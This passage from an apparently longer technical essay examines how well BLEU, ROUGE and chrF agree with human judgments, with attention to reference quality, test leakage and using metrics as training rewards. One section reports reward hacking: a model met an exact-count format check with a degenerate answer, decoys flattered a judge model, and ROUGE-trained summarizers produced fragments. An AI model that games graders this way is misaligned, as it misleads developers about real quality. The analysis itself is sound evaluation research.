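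The resulting collection, RoSE, covers 28 systems and about 22,000 summaries. ROUGE-1 recall ranked the systems well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.71 to 0.93 on three datasets. On single summaries its τ was only 0.29 to 0.47, though an early GPT-4 judge did worse, at 0.19 to 0.41. ROUGE was also much less useful for comparing systems of similar quality. On one news dataset, the researchers split the 66 possible pairs of 12 systems into six equal groups by the gap between their human scores. In the group with the smallest gaps, ROUGE-1 ordered 6 of the 11 pairs correctly, a τ of 0.09.

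These human scores measure how much of the reference a summary covers, which favours a formula that also uses the reference. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers rate the same 12 systems in three other ways on 100 of the articles. The table shows Kendall's τ between those ratings and the scores from two formulas.

| What raters compared the summary with | ROUGE-1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| The reference summary | 0.84 | 0.20 |
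| The original article | −0.21 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | −0.06 | 0.58 |

ROUGE-1 agreed closely with people who made much the same comparison by eye. It had no clear relation to the ratings based on the article, since a correlation of −0.21 across only 12 systems could be due to chance.

Article-based ratings matter because a summary's readers care about the article, but these ratings may be weaker evidence against ROUGE than they seem. Their system averages correlated at 0.93 with those from raters who had not seen the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. The raters who saw the article may therefore have been rewarding long, pleasant summaries without checking what they covered. This could also explain chrF's better result, because chrF gives recall more weight than precision and so penalizes extra length less.

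The same question applies to the best-known case against ROUGE. Tanya Goyal and colleagues reported in 2022 that readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries even though ROUGE scored them lower than those of older systems. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues found a similar pattern with human ratings on a five-point scale. BART and BRIO are smaller models trained on reference summaries, whereas GPT-3 was given only an instruction.

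| Summary | Rated against the article | Rated against the reference | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.52 | 2.93 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 3.07 | 66.4 |
| Reference | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 came first with human raters and last on overlap with the references, much like the stronger system in the simplified model. Length cannot explain its lead over BART, because their summaries were equally long on average. However, GPT-3 also came first among raters who had not seen the article, so raters may simply have liked its style. The low overlap shows that GPT-3's summaries were unlike the references, but not that they were worse, particularly since readers liked the references least.

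### Agreement is sometimes higher than in translation

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) report in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* that, on some datasets, overlap metrics agree with human judges better on summaries than on translation. If only the range of good answers mattered, we would expect the opposite. The table gives Spearman's correlation with human scores for single outputs.

| Metric | Questions in Czech | Reading comprehension | News summaries (RoSE) | English–Czech translation |
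|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.343 | 0.277 | 0.514 | 0.253 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.626 | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.222 |
| chrF++ | 0.672 | 0.541 | 0.702 | 0.234 |
| COMET-22 | 0.537 | 0.595 | 0.503 | 0.392 |

The RoSE scores count facts from the reference, which helps the formulas. The translations were also hard to tell apart. Eigler and colleagues point out that systems have long done well on English to Czech, which leaves less variation in quality for a metric to detect. COMET-22, a learned metric built for translation, also did worse there than on the other tasks. Answers to factual questions can be wrong, so their quality probably varies more.

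The software used to compute a metric can also cause a low correlation. On Czech–Ukrainian translation, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.020, while chrF++ had 0.315. The default ROUGE program discards most Cyrillic letters, which left almost no text to compare.

### Near zero for statistics, 0.70 for German law

Two studies from 2026 got very different results on long-form answers to technical questions. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) gave 50 statistics questions to five models, counting versions before and after extra training separately. People marked the answers from 0 to 5, with 40% of the mark for correctness, 35% for explanation and 25% for reasoning.

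Across all five models in the study, BLEU agreed very weakly with the human marks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.098, compared with 0.536 for the best model judge. For one of the five, a version of Mistral with extra training in statistics, BLEU's τ was −0.039, but with 50 answers, chance alone would often produce values between about −0.19 and 0.19.

BLEU measures shared wording, so it can misjudge whether an answer is correct. In an example from the paper, the reference solution gives a probability as 0.375 and a correct answer gives it as 3/8, which BLEU doesn't count as a match. In another problem, the right answer is 0.25. One response describes the problem as a Markov chain, as the reference does, but ends with about 0.05. BLEU gives credit for the shared terms, and the wrong number affects only the few n-grams that contain it. Model judges can make this mistake too, and one based on DeepSeek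 gave the response 3.5 out of 5 for correctness.

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) studied German law exams, in which students write a full analysis of a case. Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. BLEU's Pearson correlation with their average grade was 0.70, close to the 0.76 of a GPT-5.4-mini judge. With only 45 solutions, BLEU's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

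The two studies use different correlation measures, but that explains only part of the gap. If the scores are normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a τ of about 0.49, still far above 0.098.

Sharing a reference with the reviewers probably helped BLEU in the legal study. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that some correlation was to be expected because the reviewers' rubric was based on the reference solution. But a shared reference cannot be the whole explanation, since the statistics markers also defined correctness as "consistency with benchmark results", and BLEU's τ with their correctness marks was only 0.110.

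Length may also explain part of the legal correlation, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for it. The averages below come from the larger set of model solutions to the same exam cases, graded by the GPT-5.4-mini judge. They show how length can improve BLEU's agreement with the grades but can also make its scores misleading.

| Model | Average words | BLEU | Grade out of 100 |
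|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 825 | 0.010 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,422 | 0.065 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,190 | 0.101 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,355 | 0.094 | 58.9 |

If a reference solution had 3,000 words, BLEU's brevity penalty would be 0.07 for an 825-word answer and 0.69 for a 2,190-word one. The penalty alone would then create a tenfold difference, about the same as the gap between Qwen and GPT-5.4. Qwen's solutions really were worse, so the penalty moved its score in the right direction. But the penalty works against Opus, which wrote much less than Sonnet and got a lower BLEU score but a better grade.

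The legal sample also mixed very different solutions. For each case it had one by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a model, and the models ranged from weak to strong. A correlation shrinks when quality varies less. If r is the correlation in the full sample and u is the spread of quality in a narrower sample as a fraction of the original spread, the new correlation is:

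r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the relationship is linear and the formula's errors stay the same size, halving the spread in quality would reduce a correlation of 0.70 to 0.44. The Mistral answers behind the correlation of −0.039 averaged 4.3 out of 5, so their scores may have varied little. But the averages of all five models ranged from 3.1 to 4.4, so a narrow range is a less convincing explanation for the correlation of 0.098.

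The most plausible remaining difference is in the texts themselves. A German exam solution states the legal question, defines the rule's requirements, applies them to the facts and concludes, in that fixed order. Good solutions to the same case cite the same statutes and use many of the same phrases. This fits the argument about the range of acceptable outputs, and Nagl and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

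Their results on short legal questions suggest that agreement also depends on how much of the text a mistake changes. BLEU's correlation with a model judge's scores was 0.13 on these questions, compared with 0.58 and 0.42 on two sets of exam cases. The short answers include a yes-or-no decision, and getting it wrong may change only a few words. A long exam answer covers many issues, and missing one removes a whole passage that could have matched the reference. Statistics answers are more like the short legal ones, because a single wrong number can make them wrong. Neither study tested this explanation separately from length and the mix of solutions.

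### When ROUGE supplies the labels

The studies above tested formulas against human ratings. Research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model, has often used a formula as the standard instead. A hallucination detector tries to flag false answers, for example from signs that the model was uncertain. To test the detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many have used ROUGE-L for this, counting an answer as a hallucination if its F1 score against the stored answer is below a threshold such as 0.3.

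Suppose the stored answer is "Barack Obama". The response "The president who took office in early 2009 was named Barack Obama" is correct. Two of its 12 words match, so its precision is 2/12, its recall is 2/2 and its F1 is 0.286, which the rule labels a hallucination. The incorrect response "Michelle Obama" has an F1 of 0.5, which the rule labels correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested six hallucination detectors on answers from two small models, replacing the ROUGE labels with labels from GPT-4o mini. It measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows four detectors on Mistral's answers to one set of questions taken from Google searches.

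| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with model labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own words. That percentage is relative to the lower score, 0.584. Relative to the original score, 0.852, the drop is 31%. The detector's lead over guessing, which scores 0.5, shrank by a larger proportion, from 0.352 to 0.084.

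However, one detector improved on all three datasets when tested on answers from the other model, Llama. Replacing the ROUGE labels also changed which detector ranked first. In the Mistral test, semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether their meanings differ, rose from fourth of the six detectors to first. A researcher relying on ROUGE would have chosen eRank. The ROUGE labels didn't reflect any AI model's preferences, but they still favoured some detectors over others.

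Length appears to be a large part of the reason. Responses of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true. eRank and Eigenscore correlated strongly with length, at 0.76 to 0.89, so these detectors could predict the ROUGE label without detecting falsehood. Repeating sentences in the answers, without adding any information, raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE from 0.852 to as much as 0.964. False answers did tend to be longer, though, so the average length of several sampled answers still reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72 with the model's labels.

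A model produced the new labels, so the researchers checked them against human judgments. Three annotators assessed 200 answers, and their agreement was 0.723 with the model and 0.142 with ROUGE. Of the answers that ROUGE had marked as hallucinations, 40% were false by the human verdict. The researchers deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the model disagreed, so ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

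Making the answers look more like the references reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the prompt included five examples of the expected format, switching to the new labels lowered eRank's average AUROC on Llama from 0.707 to 0.678. Without examples, it fell from 0.765 to 0.638. On Mistral, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.645 even with the examples.

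## How the reference text lets error and model influence in

In the hallucination studies, ROUGE-L marked long answers as false partly because the stored answers were short. Longer stored answers would have produced different labels, and perhaps a different best detector, without any change to the formula. The same dependence exists in every metric that uses a reference, because the score is a function of two texts:

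score = f(output, reference)

The scoring function f is immune to model influence, but the reference text is not. Whoever writes the reference determines which outputs can score well. The writer may make mistakes, and even a correct reference is only one of many good wordings. In some recent tests, a language model writes the reference or drafts it for a person to correct, so the model's typical wording can affect the score.

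### Errors in human references

WMT's MQM raters usually score the human reference alongside the machine translations, which shows how good it is by the same standard. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects these ratings for 2022 to 2024. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs across 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, it ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while the two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

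The best system in each 2024 pair beat the best reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 MQM points per segment, less than the penalty for one minor error. Still, when a system corrects one of the reference's mistakes, its words no longer match the reference there.

Raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair and year. In 2024 the range was 19% to 48%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of this variation comes from the raters. The two pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors marked in the machine translations, so their raters may have been stricter. Many of the errors were minor matters of style.

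### What corrupted references do to chrF

To see how reference errors affect scores, Kim and colleagues took 705 English passages with German, Chinese and Korean references and deliberately damaged each reference in up to seven ways. They then scored the same translation against the clean reference and the damaged one, so any change in the score came from the reference.

| Change to the reference | Average change in chrF (100-point scale) |
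|---|---|
| Replaced with a translation into another language | −40.0 |
| Replaced with a neighbouring passage | −26.9 |
| Parts replaced with the English source | −25.5 |
| Typing errors added | −19.7 |
| A neighbouring passage added at the end | −13.0 |
| Meaning reversed by adding or removing a negation | −5.3 |
| Names swapped | +43.3 |

The paper treats a lower score with the damaged reference as a sign that the metric detected the damage. By that standard, chrF does well on the first six changes. But the translation itself hasn't changed, so an ideal measure of its quality would give the same score, and a loss of 40 points is a large error. Reversing the reference's meaning lowers the score by only 5.3 points, as the drug example would suggest.

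The figure for swapped names is poor evidence about the effect of names. The paper does not explain why a wrong name in the reference would raise a translation's score, let alone by 43 points, and something else seems to have changed too. With no names swapped, the two references should be identical and the rise should be zero, so fewer swaps should mean a smaller rise. Instead, the rise was 49 points for the references with the fewest swapped names and 33 for those with the most. In the paper's example, a German sentence about battery life gains the name "Weber", which is not in the English source, but most of the other wording changes as well. The altered references may have been closer in wording to the translations for some reason unrelated to names.

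Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with the clean and damaged references. For five of the seven changes, no more than two of the 36 pairs of systems switched order under any metric tested. Damage that lowers every system's score by a similar number of points doesn't change their order. Under chrF, swapped names reversed six to eight pairs, but those rankings used the same puzzling references. It is also hard to explain why chrF ranked the German systems exactly as before when every reference was in another language, because a German translation shares little with a Chinese or Korean reference beyond numerals and a few names.

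Real errors are less uniform than planted ones. For English to German in 2024, WMT had two human translations of each passage, so the researchers scored one using the other as the reference. They kept 288 passages where raters had found no error in the translation being scored. These translations averaged 59.9 on chrF when the reference was also free of errors and 52.2 when it was not. Errors in the reference may not explain all of this gap, because COMETKiwi, a learned metric that does not use the reference, also gave lower scores to the second group. Those passages may have been harder to translate or more open to different wordings, which would lower the overlap even without a mistake.

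### Good and poor references at WMT25

Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs instead of altering references. In five pairs, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic, human raters ranked the reference alone at the top. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), it ranked between 9th and 13th of about 20. The table compares system-level agreement with human raters in the two groups, measured by soft pairwise accuracy.

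| Metric | Uses the reference | Agreement with poorer references minus agreement with better ones |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | +0.199 |
| Command R7B | No | +0.201 |

BLEU and chrF lost far more than GPT-4.1, as one would expect if poor references mislead them. But Llama and Command R7B rose even though they never saw the references, so the groups must also have differed in other ways. These two probably rose because small models know Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. The systems may also have been closer in quality in the widely used languages, which would make them harder to rank. The comparison supports the claim that BLEU depends on good references, but some of the 0.151 probably comes from differences in the languages and systems.

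### One wording among many

Even a reference without errors can favour a particular style. Human translators often keep close to the order and structure of the source sentence, which produces a style known as translationese. Machine translations tend to do the same, so a literal machine translation can match a literal reference on many common phrases, while a freer translation of equal quality matches fewer.

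In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell tried to remove translationese from existing references by having linguists paraphrase them. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) reports their finding that translationese raised BLEU scores, mainly through matches of common, unspecific n-grams. References without translationese gave lower but more precise scores. A lower BLEU score can thus come from a better reference, which is another reason not to compare scores from different test sets.

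Adding paraphrases as extra references has had more modest results. When the paraphrasing is automatic, a model writes part of the reference text. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) found that automatic paraphrases rarely made BLEU worse and could moderately improve its agreement with human judges. Human paraphrases gave the best results for ranking systems, but those gains were also fairly limited.

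### How a draft can decide the winner

Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, is cheaper than translating from scratch. The person has no reason to change acceptable wording, so the final text keeps much of the machine's output.

Suppose system X translates a sentence as "the medicine brought the patient no relief" and system Y as "the drug did not improve the patient's symptoms". Both are good. If an editor starts from X's version and changes "brought" to "gave", the reference becomes "the medicine gave the patient no relief". If the editor starts from Y's version and changes "improve" to "relieve", it becomes "the drug did not relieve the patient's symptoms". These are the ROUGE-1 F1 scores:

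| | Reference edited from X's draft | Reference edited from Y's draft |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.857 | 0.267 |
| System Y | 0.267 | 0.875 |

Whichever system supplied the draft wins easily, even though the editor favoured neither system and no model took part in the scoring. A related model, trained on similar text or on the drafting model's outputs, would probably gain too if it tends to choose the same words. This follows from the mechanism, but the studies below don't isolate it.

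Post-edited references stay close to the draft in practice. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) examined 24,220 English–Hindi translations at Amazon that people had corrected from an older system's output. They counted the edits needed to turn the older system's output and a newer model's output into the corrected translation. The older system's output needed fewer edits in 55.3% of cases and the newer model's in 23.7%, with the rest tied. The obvious explanation is that the corrected translations kept wording from the drafts, though some of the gap could exist without post-editing if the older system had learned the company's usual wording.

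Dhaipule and colleagues then used post-edits as references to test several ways of training the newer model. The pass rate below is the share of segments that passed seven quality checks run by a Claude model, relative to the untrained version.

| Version of the model | BLEU | chrF | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.4 | 55.6 | – |
| Trained to imitate post-edits | 45.8 | 59.7 | +1.8 |
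| StalePO without one of its components | 41.0 | 52.3 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 52.2 | +14.9 |

StalePO, the researchers' own method, learns from the corrections without copying their wording. It had the lowest BLEU score of the four but the largest gain in quality. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and confirmed the improvement, finding a gain of 13.8 points over the untrained model. Much of that gain came from replacing formal Hindi words with the conversational ones that Amazon's style guide requires. The references often kept the formal words, so following the style guide lowered the BLEU score.

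The third row doesn't fully fit the paper's description of these metrics as inverting the ranking, because that version improved on both BLEU and the pass rate. The human check covered only StalePO, so the other pass rates depend on the model judge. The test also had no references translated from scratch, so it can't show how much of BLEU's error came from the old system's drafts and how much from having a single reference in an outdated style.

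The damage may be smaller for metrics that depend less on exact wording. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* cites a 2023 study of speech translation in which post-edited references seemed to inflate BLEU but not the learned metric COMET. But in Amazon's test, StalePO also scored lowest of all the versions on COMET, though by less than one point out of 100.

### References written entirely by models

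WMT (2026) announced that any references for its 2026 metrics task would be machine translations that either people had post-edited or software had selected and reviewed. Ten of the 16 language pairs in that year's main translation test had no human reference.

*In the Blind* reports that researchers filled the gap by having seven models translate 3,277 documents. A program then chose one translation of each as the reference, mainly by its score on MetricX, a learned metric. Models therefore influenced both the candidate references and the choice among them.

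An early version of the selection program chose about 145 documents in the wrong language, including many in fluent Russian where the task required Kazakh. The learned metrics had scored these documents above correct translations. A penalty based on automatic language identification removed them. Without it, chrF would have compared correct Kazakh translations with Russian text.

GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the references in the final set. Of the competing systems, it had the highest chrF score against this set, 64.0, but human raters placed it eighth. A calculation with invented numbers shows how a minority of the references could have this effect. If a model scores 60 against other models' references and 80 against its own, and its own make up 23% of the set, its average is 0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 80, or 64.6. The extra 4.6 points could easily move it up several places.

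This is one observation about one model, not a controlled test. GPT-5.5's wording could also have been close to the references it didn't write. The researchers published the origin of every reference, so anyone can remove the ones GPT-5.5 wrote and see whether it still comes first.

For 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, the researchers ranked 30 systems with chrF against each kind of reference. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.83 for the model-written references and 0.82 for the human ones. A reference set can therefore favour one of the models that wrote it and still rank most systems about as well as a human reference does. But that bias could still affect a choice between GPT-5.5 and a close competitor.

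The comparison also covers only language pairs that had human translations. Over all 16 pairs, with 38 systems, the model-written references reached a τ of 0.63, though the systems and texts differed. On the 100-point human scale, references from the leading commercial models were rated within two points of the strongest competing systems, while those from specialized open translation models were rated 14 to 17 points below those systems.

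### Leaked test answers

A reference can also affect the output before scoring. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, which may include published test sets. A model that has memorized the reference answers can reproduce them without the skill the test is meant to measure.

With exact match, if a share l of the answers has leaked and the model gets a share q of the other questions right, its score is:

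score = l + (1 − l) × q

If a tenth of the test had leaked, a model that answers 70% of new questions correctly would score 73%, assuming it reproduced every leaked answer. Each verdict would be correct, because the memorized answers are right, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model would get 73% on questions it has not seen.

Overlap metrics reward memorized references more than human raters do, because even a very good translation normally scores far below 1. Suppose a system's translations average 0.40 on such a metric and a tenth of the references have leaked. Reproducing those word for word raises the average to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.40, or 0.46. On BLEU's 100-point scale, that gain would be 6 points, twice the difference that human raters were likely to confirm at WMT25. If raters gave the system's own translations 85 points on average and the references 90, the same leak would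 raise the human score by only half a point.

The Amazon experiment gives an idea of how much a model can gain without seeing any test answers. Its test segments came from a different period than the training data, but training on similar post-edits still raised BLEU by 8.4 points, while the pass rate rose by only 1.8 points. The model had learned how the references were usually worded. Memorizing the references themselves could raise the score further, but the experiment did not test this.

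Outsiders often can't tell whether a leak has occurred. Kim and colleagues, for example, had the model Qwen3.5-27B translate passages from a public test set in one experiment. They could not rule out that it had already seen the passages or their references, because its developers had not documented its training data cutoff. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing a new test after training is complete and keeping the references private until they have collected the outputs.

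## What happens when a system is trained on a fixed formula

In the Amazon experiment, the model learned the references' wording by imitation. A developer can also use the metric's score as the training reward. Anything that raises the score then becomes more common in the outputs, whether or not it makes them better. The formula still gives the same text the same score, but the outputs have changed, and its agreement with human judges may not carry over to the new ones.

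### How training can widen the gap between score and quality

Most training of this kind uses reinforcement learning. The system produces several outputs for the same input, and the formula scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a translation system produces candidates A and B from the drug example. With exponential smoothing, A has a BLEU score of 0.515 and B has 0.068, so the average is about 0.29. Training on scores relative to this average would make A, which reverses the meaning, more likely and B, which is correct, less likely. BLEU favours the reference's wording over a correct paraphrase, but it doesn't favour dropping "not" in general, because a translation that matched the whole reference would score 1.

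The size of the gap depends on how hard the developer pushes. In best-of-N selection, which needs no training, a model writes N outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose score and quality have a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Measured in standard deviations, the expected gains over a single random output are:

gain in score = m
gain in quality = r × m

Here m is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for N = 10 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. If r is 0.3, choosing from 10 outputs raises the score by 1.54 and quality by 0.46, a gap of 1.08. Choosing from 1,000 raises them by 3.24 and 0.97, a gap of 2.27.

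Quality still improves in this model because the correlation holds even at extreme scores. In practice, the highest-scoring outputs may be of a kind that was rare in the validation study, such as strings of disconnected words. Quality can then fall while the score keeps rising.

### Persuading a grader and exploiting its definition

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without achieving what the developer wanted. Sometimes the output leads the grader to misapply its criterion, as flattering decoys did with the small model judge in *Local-First RSI*. In other cases, the output meets the criterion exactly but lacks something the developer wanted that the criterion doesn't cover. A fixed formula prevents the first kind of reward hacking but not the second.

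*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of exploitation. When the prompt contained only a request, three model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program that checks this requirement passed the response, while the judges gave it 2.00. The program had counted correctly, so a better counting program would also pass the response. An evaluator would have to grade whether the response answers the request in order to reject it.

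### Early attempts with BLEU and ROUGE

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) uses n-gram overlap as a reward. Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, the paper uses a variant called GLEU, which pools all n-grams from one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. Candidate A would score 0.615 and candidate B 0.077, so GLEU, like BLEU, gives the dangerous translation the higher score.

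The researchers trained their system to predict reference translations, then refined it with GLEU until its BLEU score stopped improving. For English to French, they combined eight copies of the system and asked people to rate 500 translated sentences from 0 to 6.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before the GLEU reward | 40.35 | 4.46 |
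| Neural system after the GLEU reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The reward raised BLEU by 0.81 points without improving the human rating. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the small sample, a BLEU gain too small for raters to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality.

Moving from the older system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points, or about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from the reward should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. However, the older system worked quite differently, so the rate may not apply to a small refinement of the neural one. The experiment is better evidence that the reward brought no clear benefit than that it did harm. For English to German, the reward raised the BLEU scores of single systems by about 0.4 points on the development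 data but lowered them by 0.07 on the test set. Google's researchers left the reward out of their experiments on production data because they doubted that it improved translations.

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compares training with a BLEU reward to training with a reward from BLEURT, a learned metric. The BLEU reward raised BLEU scores by 0.1 to 0.9 points in four language pairs. With the BLEURT reward, BLEU fell in three of the four, most sharply for Japanese to English, from 28.81 to 20.75. Crowdworkers compared translations in three of the language pairs, including Japanese to English. They found that translations from the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning, although the effect on adequacy was uneven. The test was small, with 50 comparisons for each pair of models, but it suggests that a large fall in BLEU can accompany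 an improvement.

Training a summarizer with a ROUGE reward visibly damaged its summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a news summarizer in three ways: by imitating reference summaries, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and with a mixture of both. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
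|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the highest ROUGE scores and the least readable summaries. These summaries often ended in short, broken-off sentences. One summary of a motor race contained the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps" and ended with the single words "In" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article.

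The formula suggests why fragments would pay. If the reward was F1, like the scores in the table, then for a reference of m words and a summary of n words it simplifies to:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

An extra word adds 1 to the denominator. It also adds 1 to the longest common subsequence (LCS) if it extends the match. The expected score therefore rises whenever:

probability that the word extends the match > ROUGE-L / 2

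At the trained model's average score of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 20% chance of matching. Common words such as "in" and "and" may well have that chance, even when they aren't part of a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The model trained on the mixed objective avoided the damage. Its summaries had higher ROUGE scores than the imitation model's and slightly better human ratings. The imitation part of the training penalized broken sentences, so the ROUGE part could influence the choice of content without ruining the prose.

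In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with learned reward models, which are neural models trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer. One test used best-of-N selection, which generates N summaries of a text and keeps the one with the highest score, with N as high as 2,048. Summaries selected with ROUGE were significantly worse than those selected with the reward model, and their quality deteriorated much sooner as N increased. The simple normal model cannot produce such a decline, so ROUGE's relation to quality must have weakened or reversed among the highest-scoring summaries. Unstable training cannot explain the result, because best-of-N selection leaves the summarizer unchanged.

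### BLEUBERI: a BLEU reward that worked

These results helped discourage the use of overlap metrics as rewards. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried them again with modern language models and general requests, and got much better results.

They first tested how well BLEU predicts people's preferences. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and had other language models write references. BLEU agreed with a user if the answer the user preferred got the higher score.

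| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small Qwen model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference each from five models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU scored more than 72%, only a few points behind the reward models. But it needed good references, and with those from the small Qwen model it did worse than choosing the longer answer.

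The references from Gemini, a strong model, probably did less well because of their length. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, making the answer 20% longer more than doubles its brevity penalty factor, from 0.030 to 0.064. At 1.6 times, the same change raises the factor by only about 30%. BLEU with very long references therefore comes close to simply preferring the longer answer. Chang and colleagues suggest another reason, that the extra unmatched n-grams obscure useful differences.

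For training, they collected 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and BLEU scored each answer against a reference. Language models had written about half of these references, so they could still influence the scores. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

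| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU scored almost as high as training with the reward model on both Qwen models, and slightly higher on Llama. As a control, training the Qwen models with random rewards raised the larger model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four, so the gains with BLEU did not come from the training procedure alone. The developers' own finished versions of the models still scored much higher, for example 51.2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

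Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The paper concludes that the two versions are equally good, but these percentages count every tie in favour of the BLEU-trained version. The reward-model-trained version won outright in 40% of the 240 judgments. At least one rater chose a tie in 57 of the pairs, so the BLEU-trained version won outright in at most 36% of the judgments. The ratings therefore support the claim that the two versions are close in quality, but they don't show an advantage for the BLEU-trained version.

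The BLEU-trained model fared better on an automatic check of factual claims, where it outscored the version trained with a reward model on two of three question sets and scored about the same on the third.

Chang and colleagues attribute their success, compared with earlier attempts, to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The starting models probably matter most. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces, and a modern language model rarely ends an answer with a stray "And", so it has little chance to learn that such fragments score well. Qwen's developers had also not yet trained these models as assistants, so many of their answers probably had obvious faults, such as a missing part or the wrong format. BLEU separates poor outputs from decent ones better than it separates decent ones from each other.

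The training was also short, with one pass through 5,000 prompts, whereas Google's researchers continued until BLEU stopped improving. BLEUBERI shows that a moderate amount of training on BLEU can help a fluent but unfinished model. It did not fully explore longer training, so it leaves open whether quality would eventually decline, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues selected more and more strongly on ROUGE.

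### What BLEU gained at WMT25 from not being a target

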